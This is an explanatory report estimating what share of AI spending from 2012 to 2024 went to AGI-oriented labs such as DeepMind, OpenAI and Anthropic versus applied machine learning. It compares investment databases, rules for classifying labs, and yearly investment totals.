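# How much AI spending went to AGI-oriented labs and how much to applied machine learning, 2012–2024

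## What is being divided, and why anyone wants to know

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people or better, though definitions vary. Between 2012 and 2024, a few organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, raised and spent money with the stated aim of building it. Many more companies spent money on applied machine learning, which means systems built for a particular product or task, such as ranking advertisements, translating text or reading medical scans. The yearly totals for AI investment in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, add up to about $1.6 trillion for 2013 to 2024. That figure includes mergers and acquisitions but leaves out what large technology companies spent on their own AI work.

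The split matters because people disagree about what motivated the spending. Some critics hold that talk of AGI, including warnings about it, attracted the money that built modern AI. *The AGI Mythology* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into chips and data centres, and that predictions of catastrophe do the same by making the systems look all-powerful. An opinion essay in Salon (2024) makes the same charge against Dario Amodei, Shane Legg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had all voiced fears that AGI could wipe out humanity and had all founded or co-founded leading AI companies.

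Others hold that commercial returns would have drawn the money anyway. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whatever choices people make. They estimate that there was enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, only from about 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the view that automation is inevitable.

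Spending shares cannot show which of these positions is right, because they don't reveal why the money was spent. An investor may back an AGI-oriented lab for its subscription revenue, and an advertising company may buy chips because a rival is talking about AGI. The economist Storm (2025), who expects the boom to disappoint, traces it to a belief that AI will raise productivity and profits, which an investor can hold with or without AGI in mind. Still, if the labs took only a few per cent of the money, AGI talk cannot have drawn in most of it directly, and anyone who blames such talk for the whole boom has to show how it drew in the rest indirectly.

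### Deep learning and the starting year

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Deep learning does this with a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer, slightly changes the weights that contributed to the error, and repeats this many times. The method was decades old by 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a network, later nicknamed AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the nearest rival.

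AlexNet ran on two consumer graphics cards. Its success suggested that more data and computing power, both of which a company can buy, would bring better results. The method also improved photo search, speech recognition and the ranking of advertisements, so companies had reason to want it whether or not they believed in AGI. Google bought the start-up of AlexNet's three creators in 2013, and one of them, Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. AGI-oriented labs and applied machine learning therefore share a technique and some of the same people.

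### The organisations

DeepMind is the oldest of the main AGI-oriented labs. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI was announced in December 2015 as a non-profit and added a commercial arm in 2019, with Microsoft as its largest corporate backer. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, in 2021 according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Anthropic has no parent company, but Amazon and Google have invested in it. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs only in 2025. Whether Meta's earlier research counts as AGI-oriented depends on the rule used to interpret a company's stated aims.

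The largest corporate users of applied machine learning over the period included Google (search, advertising, translation, YouTube), Meta (feeds and advertising), Amazon (product recommendations and warehouses) and, in China, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Much of this work consists of recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or advertisements a user sees and can be very large. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the algorithms behind the Instagram feed as large transformers, the type of network also used in chatbots.

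Google owns an AGI-oriented lab and is also one of the biggest users of applied machine learning. Microsoft and Amazon supply both kinds of work as hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. They rent the same sort of machine to OpenAI or Anthropic as to a bank or a hospital.

### Four quantities that can be divided

Research and development (R&D) spending is what a company records as an expense each year for researchers' pay, experiments and related costs. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported R&D spending of $49.3 billion for 2024, up from $45.4 billion in 2023. These totals cover everything Alphabet develops, including products that don't use AI.

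Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Adding it to R&D expense counts some servers twice, because R&D expense includes depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its working life. When Alphabet buys a server, it pays at once, but its profits fall only in later years, as heise online's *Alphabet earns over 100 billion USD net profit for the first time* explains. Depreciation made up $1.4 billion of the $3.9 billion rise in Alphabet's R&D expense in 2024.

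Private investment is money that privately held companies raise from outside investors, mainly venture capital and private equity funds. Stanford HAI also reports a wider total, corporate investment, which adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Neither includes companies' internal spending, such as the budget Google gives DeepMind or the servers Meta buys for its feeds, and this is a big omission. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* cites an experimental estimate that companies and public bodies in the European Union put as much as €294 billion into AI-related assets in 2023, more than twice the venture capital that AI firms raised worldwide that year.

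Compute is computing capacity, which AI companies use for research, training models and inference (running a trained model to serve users). Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Amazon's Trainium2 chip reaches 1,299 trillion on the same measure, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e. The unit compares chips by peak speed, though their speed in practice may vary.

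The four quantities cannot be added together, and the deals between cloud companies and labs show why most clearly. The US competition regulator studied three of them in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Public reports put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. The agreements commit the labs to spend a large portion of the money on the investor's own cloud, an arrangement that FTC staff call "circular spending". Suppose Microsoft invests a dollar in OpenAI and OpenAI pays it back to rent chips for research:

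- An investment database may record the dollar when OpenAI receives it.
- OpenAI's accounts contain it again, as a research cost.
- Microsoft's purchase of the chips appears in Microsoft's capex.
- The chips themselves appear in any count of the compute that OpenAI uses.

Adding the first three would count the same dollar of computing about three times, and the last is measured in a different unit.

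### Yearly flows and accumulated stocks

Spending is a flow, an amount per year, while installed chips are a stock, an amount that exists on a given date. For the stock, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts all the AI chips sold up to its release at more than 15 million H100e. Its *Data Insights* tracks a flow, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

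Turning one into the other takes assumptions. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. To estimate how many chips the company was using on the last day of 2024, Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to the two totals and read off the rate of spending at the turn of the year, about $3.58 billion a year. It then assumed a price of about $1.95 for an hour of one H100e. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

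$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The plausible range is 145,000 to 298,000. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 384,000 H100e on the same date based on electricity capacity, and 506,000, roughly a third more, based on cloud spending.

A stock of chips also reflects recent years more than early ones. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, so two-thirds of the later figure was added in 2024. How the chips in use in December 2024 were divided is therefore poor evidence of how companies divided their spending in 2015.

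### The share and its terms

The calculation itself is simple:

share = spending by AGI-oriented labs ÷ all AI spending

Every term in the question needs a definition. "Spending" may mean any of the quantities above, and the choice changes the result. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in October 2024 is 4.4% of the $151.5 billion of private AI investment that Stanford HAI reports for the year, but 2.6% of the $253.0 billion of corporate investment.

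Spending "by" a lab is ambiguous when one company pays for chips and another benefits. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and before 2026 it paid OpenAI 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI excludes this computing from OpenAI's total but includes the equivalent in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it. Such decisions may change its estimates for the two labs by 10% to 25%.

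Measuring spending on "AGI-oriented labs" requires a rule for which labs qualify, and investment databases have no such category. Analysts often use a related category instead, such as generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), but the figures for it differ widely between databases. For 2025, the OECD reports $35.3 billion of venture capital for generative AI firms, 14% of its $258.7 billion AI total. Stanford HAI reports $170.9 billion of private investment in generative AI, about half of its $344.7 billion total. Private investment is somewhat broader than venture capital, but the two AI totals are much closer together than the generative AI figures, so most of the gap probably comes from how each database labels companies.

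"All AI spending" has the least certain boundary. A narrow definition covers only companies that sell AI. A broad one also includes the servers behind every recommender system, and perhaps the data centres that house them, which makes the labs' share of the total smaller.

### The records and the years they cover

Stanford HAI takes its investment figures from Quid, a data company, and counts private investment only in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The OECD uses Preqin, another commercial database, and its latest edition covers nearly 85,000 deals in more than 33,000 firms. Roland Tricot, who analysed deals from 2012 to 2020 in an earlier OECD study, warned that the data missed some deals and needed some extrapolation. The OECD also notes that the categories in its Preqin data overlap and do not sum to the AI total.

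Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* compiles data on the labs' revenue, funding, staff and compute, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the compute that five developers use. Epoch AI also records how many arithmetic operations went into training individual models. Those records cover the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains how much experimentation comes before that run.

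| Record | What it counts | Unit | First year | Separates AGI-oriented labs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, venture capital | Venture capital deals in AI firms | Dollars a year | 2012 | No |
| Stanford HAI, investment totals | Private investment, acquisitions, minority stakes, public offerings | Dollars a year | 2013 | No |
| Stanford HAI, focus areas | Private investment by field | Dollars a year | 2018 | No; one category combines models, infrastructure, research and governance |
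| Stanford HAI, generative AI | Private investment in generative AI companies | Dollars a year | 2019 | Only roughly |
| Company accounts, such as those of Alphabet | R&D expense and capex for all purposes | Dollars a year | Before 2012 | Rarely |
| Epoch AI, company data | Compute spending of OpenAI and Anthropic | Dollars a year | 2022 | Yes |
| Epoch AI, chip users | Compute used by five developers | H100e at year end | December 2023 | Yes |
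| Epoch AI, training runs | Computation in the final training run | Operations per model | Before 2012 | Yes, by developer |

No spending record in the table both covers 2012 to 2024 and separates AGI-oriented labs from everyone else. The OECD series goes back far enough, with AI firms raising about $8.3 billion of venture capital in its first year, but it has no category for the labs. The records that do name them start in 2022 or later. Quid's figures also exclude Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Quid has no breakdown by field for 2012 to 2017, so a division of the money in those years has to rest on the accounts of individual companies and on single deals, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind.

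## Which organisations count as AGI-oriented

Adding up what AGI-oriented labs spent requires a list of the labs. In 2017 and 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, tried to list every active project to build AGI. Neither list includes Google Brain, and two of the four largest projects on the 2020 list simulate brains. A spending total based on these lists would differ greatly from one based on what most people now mean by an AGI lab.

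### The two surveys of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 projects in 30 countries. Most belonged to universities or companies, and most were in the United States.

In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the 2017 count with a wider search. They again read the field's own journal and conference papers and ran keyword searches on the web and in Google Scholar. They also searched the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. A project counted as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, such as a paper, a blog post or an updated website, even if it had since closed.

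To be listed, a project had to describe its goal as AGI or be working on something that others consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques counted only if they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought there were too many deep learning groups to examine individually, and that including them all would show only that deep learning was popular.

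The researchers also recounted the 2017 projects using what they had learned since. The table compares the results. Some projects belong to two types of institution, so the counts by type add up to slightly more than the totals.

| | Found by the 2017 survey | Active in 2017, as known in 2020 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries, including partners | 30 | 36 | 37 |
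| Private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Stock-market-listed companies | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Non-profits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Small (about 5 full-time staff or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small to medium (about 5 to 15) | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium (about 15 to 30) | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium to large (about 30 to 50) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
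| Large (about 50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The number of AGI projects identified rose from 45 in the 2017 survey to 72 in the 2020 survey, almost entirely because of better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 24 were already active in 2017 but were missed by the first survey. The new search methods found 26 of the 39. All but two of the 39 had roughly 15 staff or fewer, so the first survey had probably found nearly every project large enough to matter for a spending total.

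Companies ran 45 of the 72 projects active in 2020. Thirty-two projects were based in the United States, five in China and four in the United Kingdom, and most of the rest were spread over 20 other countries.

The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Blue Brain, in Lausanne, builds detailed computer simulations of the mouse brain. The Human Brain Project, also led from Lausanne, studies and simulates the brain, and the European Commission committed $1 billion to it over ten years from 2013. Both are on the list because Fitzgerald and colleagues treat a computer copy of a working brain as a kind of AGI. People who say that AGI hype drove the AI boom rarely mean brain simulation, and including the two projects would distort any total for the early years, when $1 billion was a large sum in the field.

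Neither survey can supply such a total anyway. The researchers recorded seven things about each project: its type of institution, whether its code was open, its military links, country, goals, attention to safety, and size. Funding entered only as one of several signs of size, behind the number of staff, because projects often don't publish it. Individual profiles mention money where a figure happened to be public:

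- Google bought DeepMind for $650 million.
- Technology investors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI when they founded it.
- Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, explicitly to develop AGI.
- Cycorp, a Texas company that has been building a database of common-sense knowledge since 1984, received a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military.

A purchase price, a pledge, an investment and a fee for applied work do not add up to annual spending on AGI.

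Fitzgerald and colleagues describe their count of 72 projects as a lower bound because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, which suggests that about six more were not yet public in 2020. They also stress that borderline cases are a matter of judgement. They included Tencent AI Lab, which expressed no interest in AGI on its website, because Tencent had reported that one of its game-playing programs would help it towards AGI. They left out Google Brain, although its researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, because it was "not sufficiently focused" on the goal.

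Fitzgerald and colleagues' exclusion of most deep learning has held up worst. They warned that the field would look substantially different from their picture of it if AGI could come from deep learning. OpenAI and DeepMind have since bet on large deep learning models, as has Anthropic, which did not yet exist in 2020. Companies that never mentioned AGI have trained similar models.

### Three rules for drawing the line

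There are at least three ways to decide whose spending counts:

- Stated aim: an organisation counts if its leaders say it is trying to build AGI.
- Technical approach: an organisation counts if it trains large general-purpose models, whatever its leaders say.
- Organisational unit: only the division with the AGI mission counts, and the rest of the company does not. DeepMind is in and the rest of Google is out.

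The unit rule used here determines how much of a company to count and selects the division based on the division's stated aim.

A definition of AGI labs can easily shift from organisations' stated goals to the type of research they do. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts what AGI labs should do to reduce risk. They define AGI labs as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI and name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They then extend the term to Microsoft and Meta because those companies "conduct similar research", such as training very large models. The broader definition does little harm in a survey about safety practices, but in a spending total it could add the data-centre spending of two of the world's largest technology companies.

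The table applies the three rules to six hard cases.

| Organisation | Stated aim | Technical approach | Organisational unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Out | In, once it trained large language models | Out until April 2023, then in as part of Google DeepMind |
| Facebook AI Research (FAIR) | One project in by 2020; all of Meta arguably in from January 2024 | In for its large language models | In only for the part with an AGI mission |
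| Microsoft Research | AI group in, though its wording is vague | In for its large models | AI group in, rest of Microsoft out |
| Baidu | Research arm in, on weak evidence | In for its Ernie language models | Research arm in, search and advertising out |
| Mistral | In only if its leaders name AGI as the goal | In | All or nothing |
| Scale AI | In only if its leaders name AGI as the goal | Out, as mainly a supplier of data | All or nothing |

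FAIR is the research lab that Facebook, now Meta, set up under the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. The 2020 survey includes only one of its projects, CommAI, which aimed to develop "general-purpose artificial agents" and had a staff of very roughly 15 to 30. Constellation Research's *Meta's Zuckerberg lays out AI vision with heavy dose of open source* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as later saying that FAIR had worked on general intelligence for more than a decade. Fortune (2024) reported instead that AGI "was historically never the company's main concern", and that LeCun thought it was a long way off. Ten years of FAIR's budget would count as AGI-oriented under Zuckerberg's description, but only a small part of it would under the survey's classification.

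The technical rule, which is based on large general-purpose models, classifies Meta's work differently again. It includes GenAI, a team separate from FAIR that was building large language models for Meta's products by 2023 and developed Llama 2. It leaves out much of FAIR's work in translation and computer vision.

It is unclear how much of Microsoft Research's AI group counts as AGI-oriented. The group had more than 100 researchers, and its website described developing "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence", which may or may not mean AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that much of the group's work had little to do with AGI. They tried to measure only the AGI part of each mixed project, and put the group at about 30 to 50 staff. An estimate based on the group's whole budget would cover at least twice as many people.

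Baidu, the Chinese search company, is on the 2020 list because its research arm said in 2018 that it was working on AGI. By 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues no longer saw AGI as a significant theme there. Applied strictly, the stated-aim rule would count Baidu's research for a year or two and then drop it, even if the same people kept doing the same work.

Mistral and Scale AI have no larger parent in the period, so the unit rule doesn't divide them. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, trains and sells large language models. The technical rule includes all its spending, but a company can sell such models without promising AGI. Scale AI prepares the data that other companies use to train and test their models, which makes it closer to a supplier than to a lab. OpenAI and Meta already include what they pay Scale AI in their own costs, so counting Scale AI too would count that money twice.

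A deal from just after the period shows how hard it is to classify suppliers. In 2025 Meta agreed a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI and brought in Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead what Fortune (2025) calls Meta's superintelligence effort. The deal is an investment in a data company if classified by what Scale AI sells, but one of the largest AGI investments ever made if classified by Meta's stated purpose.

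### Google in 2023 and Meta in 2024

On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the two teams would become "a single, focused unit" and wrote of the potential of "AI - and ultimately AGI" to transform society (Google DeepMind, 2023). Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, wrote in a separate post that the new group would serve the "bold and responsible development of general AI" (quoted in Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*). The rest of Google Research stayed outside the merger, under James Manyika, according to Daily Research News' *Google Merges DeepMind and Brain AI Units* (2023).

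Suppose, with invented figures, that Google was spending $1 billion a year on DeepMind, $1 billion on Google Brain and $8 billion on all its other AI work. Under the unit rule:

- Share on 19 April = $1 billion ÷ $10 billion = 10%
- Share on 20 April = $2 billion ÷ $10 billion = 20%

The AGI-oriented share doubles overnight, although Google is spending no more and the same researchers are running the same experiments. Under the technical rule, the share is 20% on both days, assuming all the work of both groups counts, because Google Brain was already training large language models.

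Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind in the AI race. Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster and make decisions more simply. Google may therefore have spent more on large models afterwards than two separate teams would have. Hassabis also promised close work with Google's product divisions and added a vice-president of product to the leadership team, so counting the whole unit as AGI-oriented from then on meant counting some product development too.

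Meta's label changed on 18 January 2024, when Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that the company was working towards general intelligence. The caption, quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta is all in on open source AGI, says Zuckerberg*, reads "Our long-term vision is to build general intelligence." Two months later, an article on the company's engineering website (Meta, 2024) repeated the vision and used the term "artificial general intelligence". Zuckerberg also moved FAIR closer to the GenAI team.

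Most of the money was already being spent when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's goal was to create artificial general intelligence. Meta had received 150,000 H100 chips in 2023, before the announcement, according to an outside estimate cited in an article from The Verge that appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Mark Zuckerberg's new goal is creating artificial general intelligence*. That was as many as Microsoft received and at least three times as many as any other company. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024 and, including its other chips, computing power equal to nearly 600,000 H100s.

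If Zuckerberg's statement in an Instagram video makes the whole of Meta AGI-oriented, the computing power reclassified exceeds OpenAI's total use at the time, even by the higher of Epoch AI's two estimates. Meta's total includes the chips used to select Instagram posts and advertisements. If only the training of large models counts as AGI-oriented, the statement reclassifies almost no computing power, because Meta was training Llama models before and after it.

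### Whether stated aims are marketing

One objection to the stated-aim rule is that companies talk about AGI to attract attention. The 2020 survey supports this for small companies. Besides the 72 active projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 that said they worked on AGI but showed little sign of doing so. The researchers suggest that some used the term to gain attention, for instance in search results, and that AGI may be "a valuable brand". Official goals can also be incomplete, as only three of the 45 corporate projects on the main list gave profit as a goal.

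Some people who want AGI make a similar complaint about the large labs. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, write that several large efforts, "most notably DeepMind", had only "nominally" been working on AGI, and that focused work on it had little funding. They argue that purely statistical methods are unlikely to lead to AGI. By their standard, the AGI-oriented share of spending would be close to zero throughout the period. Voss runs Aigo.ai, which takes a different approach and would benefit if investors agreed with him. Their argument still exposes a weakness in the technical rule, which counts large general-purpose models as AGI work only because many people now expect AGI to come from them.

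Meta is the clearest example of a large organisation whose products differ from its aim. In January 2024, Zuckerberg had neither a timeline for AGI nor an exact definition of it. Meta later promised "superintelligence", but Fortune observed in 2025 that the company was actually pitching a personal assistant in smart glasses.

A stated aim can change what an organisation does, even if its leaders chose the words for effect. In an interview with The Verge, quoted in OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg's new goal is creating artificial general intelligence*, Zuckerberg gave two reasons for announcing the goal: Meta's future products would need general intelligence, and "a lot of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems". An aim that attracts researchers affects which projects get staff and how much the company pays them. In 2025 Meta was offering sums in the hundreds of millions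 of dollars to recruit leading researchers from its rivals.

This reply is more convincing for salaries than for chips. A company may need to talk about AGI to hire a particular scientist, but it can buy chips without mentioning AGI, as Meta did in 2023 when it bought 150,000 processors. Zuckerberg's first reason also weakens the division between AGI and applied work, because it treats general intelligence as a way to improve Meta's products.

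An early statement that a lab was pursuing AGI is better evidence of what its money was for than a recent one, because naming that goal probably put off more investors in 2010 than in 2024. Hassabis recalls that when DeepMind started in 2010, many people thought general AI was far-fetched science fiction. He has an interest in telling the story that way, but Schuett and colleagues also say that AGI was a fringe subject until recently.

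A short core list of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic suits 2012 to 2024, because all three pursued AGI from the start. Google Brain and Meta's large-model teams belong on a separate line, counted from their first large models rather than from when the companies announced AGI as a goal. Adding that line to the core gives the total that went into the kind of technology the labs build. This total is broader than the money that went to the labs themselves, and closer to what investment databases measure when they group companies by the models they build.

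## What investment databases show

In 2024, the database categories closest to AGI-oriented labs received between about a quarter and a third of private AI investment. Generative AI, a wider category, received 23% to 51%, depending on the database. All of these categories are proxies for the labs, and each database defines them differently.

Adding up individual deals gives a lower share. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI announced four large funding rounds in 2024, worth $22.6 billion in total. That is about 15% of the private investment that Stanford HAI reports for the year.

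### How each database finds an AI company

Kariuki (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, describes how Quid compiles the figures that Stanford HAI publishes:

1. Quid holds profiles of more than 8 million public and private companies.
2. It searches their business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning".
3. For the private investment series, it keeps the companies that have raised more than $1.5 million.
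4. A second search, for "generative AI", "gen AI" or "generative artificial intelligence", picks out the generative AI companies.

The result depends on how companies describe themselves. A farm machinery maker that advertises machine learning may match the first search, and everything it raises then counts as AI investment, including the money it spends on tractors. The second search could miss a lab that calls itself a research company and never uses the phrase "generative AI".

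*Tracking AI Investment*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also searched company descriptions for AI-related words, but it counted only equity investment (purchases of shares) in companies not listed on a stock exchange. This includes venture capital, private equity and acquisitions, but not loans or grants.

CSET later loosened its definition. In CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, an online tool for comparing countries, a company counts if it passes any one of three tests:

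- Its business description matches CSET's keyword search.
- Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups and their funding, tags it as an AI company.
- A separate CSET list credits it with at least one AI publication, conference paper or patent.

Under the third test, a private manufacturer with a single AI patent could have all its share sales counted in the total. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics* documents a newer version of the data, which uses two criteria instead of three but keeps a "deliberately broad approach". A broad definition mostly adds companies that apply AI to some other business, which lowers the labs' share.

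Crunchbase bases its AI tag on submissions from registered users. CSET considers Crunchbase's data fairly complete but warns that outsiders can see little of how the company collects and classifies it. Crunchbase's annual figures also include a category for foundation model companies, which train large general-purpose models. Of the categories in use, this is the closest to what most people mean by an AGI lab.

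S&P Global, a financial data company, tracks generative AI in two layers. The infrastructure layer covers chip makers, cloud providers and software tools. The applications layer covers everything built on top, and S&P Global also counts foundation model developers in it.

These databases have overlapping sources. Quid takes its deals from S&P Global's Capital IQ service and fills the gaps from Crunchbase. CSET's first count used Crunchbase and Refinitiv, another commercial database, and its later data use Crunchbase alone. Two of them may therefore give similar figures because they use the same records, and any differences are more likely to come from how they classify companies than from which deals they include.

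### What the databases leave out

Like Stanford HAI's totals, the other databases leave out companies' internal spending. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which charts CSET's figures, explains that the data include large technology companies' investments in start-ups but not their internal spending. The records therefore leave out DeepMind's funding after Google bought it in 2014.

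Investment databases omit technology companies' internal spending on both AGI and applied machine learning, so it is hard to say whether including it would raise or lower the AGI-oriented labs' share. That depends on whether the companies' own budgets lean more towards AGI than venture capital does.

Investment databases may also miss deals with unusual structures. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer of large models, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August, for about $2.5 billion. Kariuki lists both as acquisitions, but a database that covers only share purchases could omit a licence fee.

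Many deals have no public price. CSET estimates each missing price using the median for deals at a similar stage in the same country and year. According to Our World in Data, these estimates make up about 40% of the total in CSET's current data. The method works acceptably for ordinary start-ups but poorly for a company like OpenAI, whose funding rounds are many times larger than the median.

### The yearly totals from 2013 to 2024

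The table gives Stanford HAI's corporate investment, the wider of its two totals.

| Year | Corporate AI investment, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 |
| 2014 | 19.0 |
| 2015 | 25.4 |
| 2016 | 33.8 |
| 2017 | 53.7 |
| 2018 | 79.6 |
| 2019 | 103.3 |
| 2020 | 221.9 |
| 2021 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 252.3 |

Stanford HAI has since revised the 2024 figure slightly, to $253.0 billion.

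The highest total came in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Acquisitions made up $175.4 billion of it, private investment $145.4 billion, and minority stakes and public offerings the remaining $40 billion or so. Acquisitions are a doubtful measure of spending on AI because the money goes to the acquired company's previous owners, who may spend it on anything, whereas a funding round usually gives the company itself money to hire people and rent computers.

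Very little of the $360.7 billion can have gone to AGI-oriented labs. Google paid for DeepMind internally, Anthropic was in its first year, and xAI did not exist. That leaves OpenAI. Even if Microsoft had paid the whole of its $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI in 2021:

- Share of corporate investment = $13.75 billion ÷ $360.7 billion ≈ 4%
- Share of private investment = $13.75 billion ÷ $145.4 billion ≈ 9%

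The true shares must have been lower, since Microsoft had invested the first $1 billion in 2019 and took part in later rounds.

The companies that raised the most in 2021, including Databricks, worked on data management and self-driving cars, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robot prices drop, AI investments, ethics worries increase*. Investors closed 15 rounds of $500 million or more that year, compared with four in 2020. Drug discovery and cancer research received the most private investment in 2020. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* puts the total at more than $13.8 billion, 4.5 times the 2019 figure.

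Start-ups of all kinds were raising record sums in 2021. Gené Teare, Crunchbase's senior data editor, said in Tech Brew's *AI startups had a blockbuster year in 2024* (2025) that by 2024 "everything is down from 2021 except for AI". The 2021 peak therefore probably reflects a general investment boom more than anything specific to AI, let alone AGI.

These totals also vary by edition. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* first put private investment in 2021 at $93.5 billion, but the later figure is $145.4 billion, 56% higher. Kariuki explains that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which sometimes raises the totals for past years. The same $13.75 billion would be 15% of the first figure but 9% of the revised one.

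### What happened after ChatGPT

Total investment fell in 2022 and again in 2023. Over the two years it dropped by $159.7 billion, and acquisitions account for $93.1 billion of the fall. Generative AI moved the other way. Kariuki reports $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI for 2024, which was 18.7% more than in 2023 and over 8.5 times the 2022 level. Working backwards from those growth rates gives approximate figures for the earlier years:

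| Year | Private AI investment | Generative AI | Everything else | Generative AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $113.0 billion | about $4 billion | about $109 billion | 4% |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | about $28.6 billion | about $75.7 billion | 27% |
| 2024 | $150.8 billion | $33.9 billion | $116.9 billion | 23% |

Generative AI's share of AI funding rose from about 4% in 2022 to 27% in 2023, partly because the labs and similar companies raised far more than before and partly because funding for the rest of the field fell by almost a third. That decline complicates any claim that the labs drew money into AI as a whole. Funding for the rest of the field recovered only in 2024, when it grew faster than funding for generative AI.

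Part of the swing may come from changes in how companies describe themselves. Quid's search finds companies by the phrase "generative AI", which they had good reason to add to their descriptions after ChatGPT's success. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025) cautions that this could cause some misclassification.

### CSET's count for 2019

CSET found nearly $40 billion of equity investment in private AI companies in 2019, across more than 3,100 deals. The dollar total includes only deals with a published value. U.S. companies received $25.2 billion, or 64%.

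Stanford HAI's total for the same year is $103.3 billion. Several differences in method help to explain the gap:

- Quid includes public offerings and deals involving listed companies, while CSET leaves out companies on a stock exchange.
- Quid's definition of private investment covers new debt as well as new shares.
- CSET's headline figure leaves out deals without a published price.
- Quid has gone on adding companies to past years, while the CSET study stopped in late 2019.

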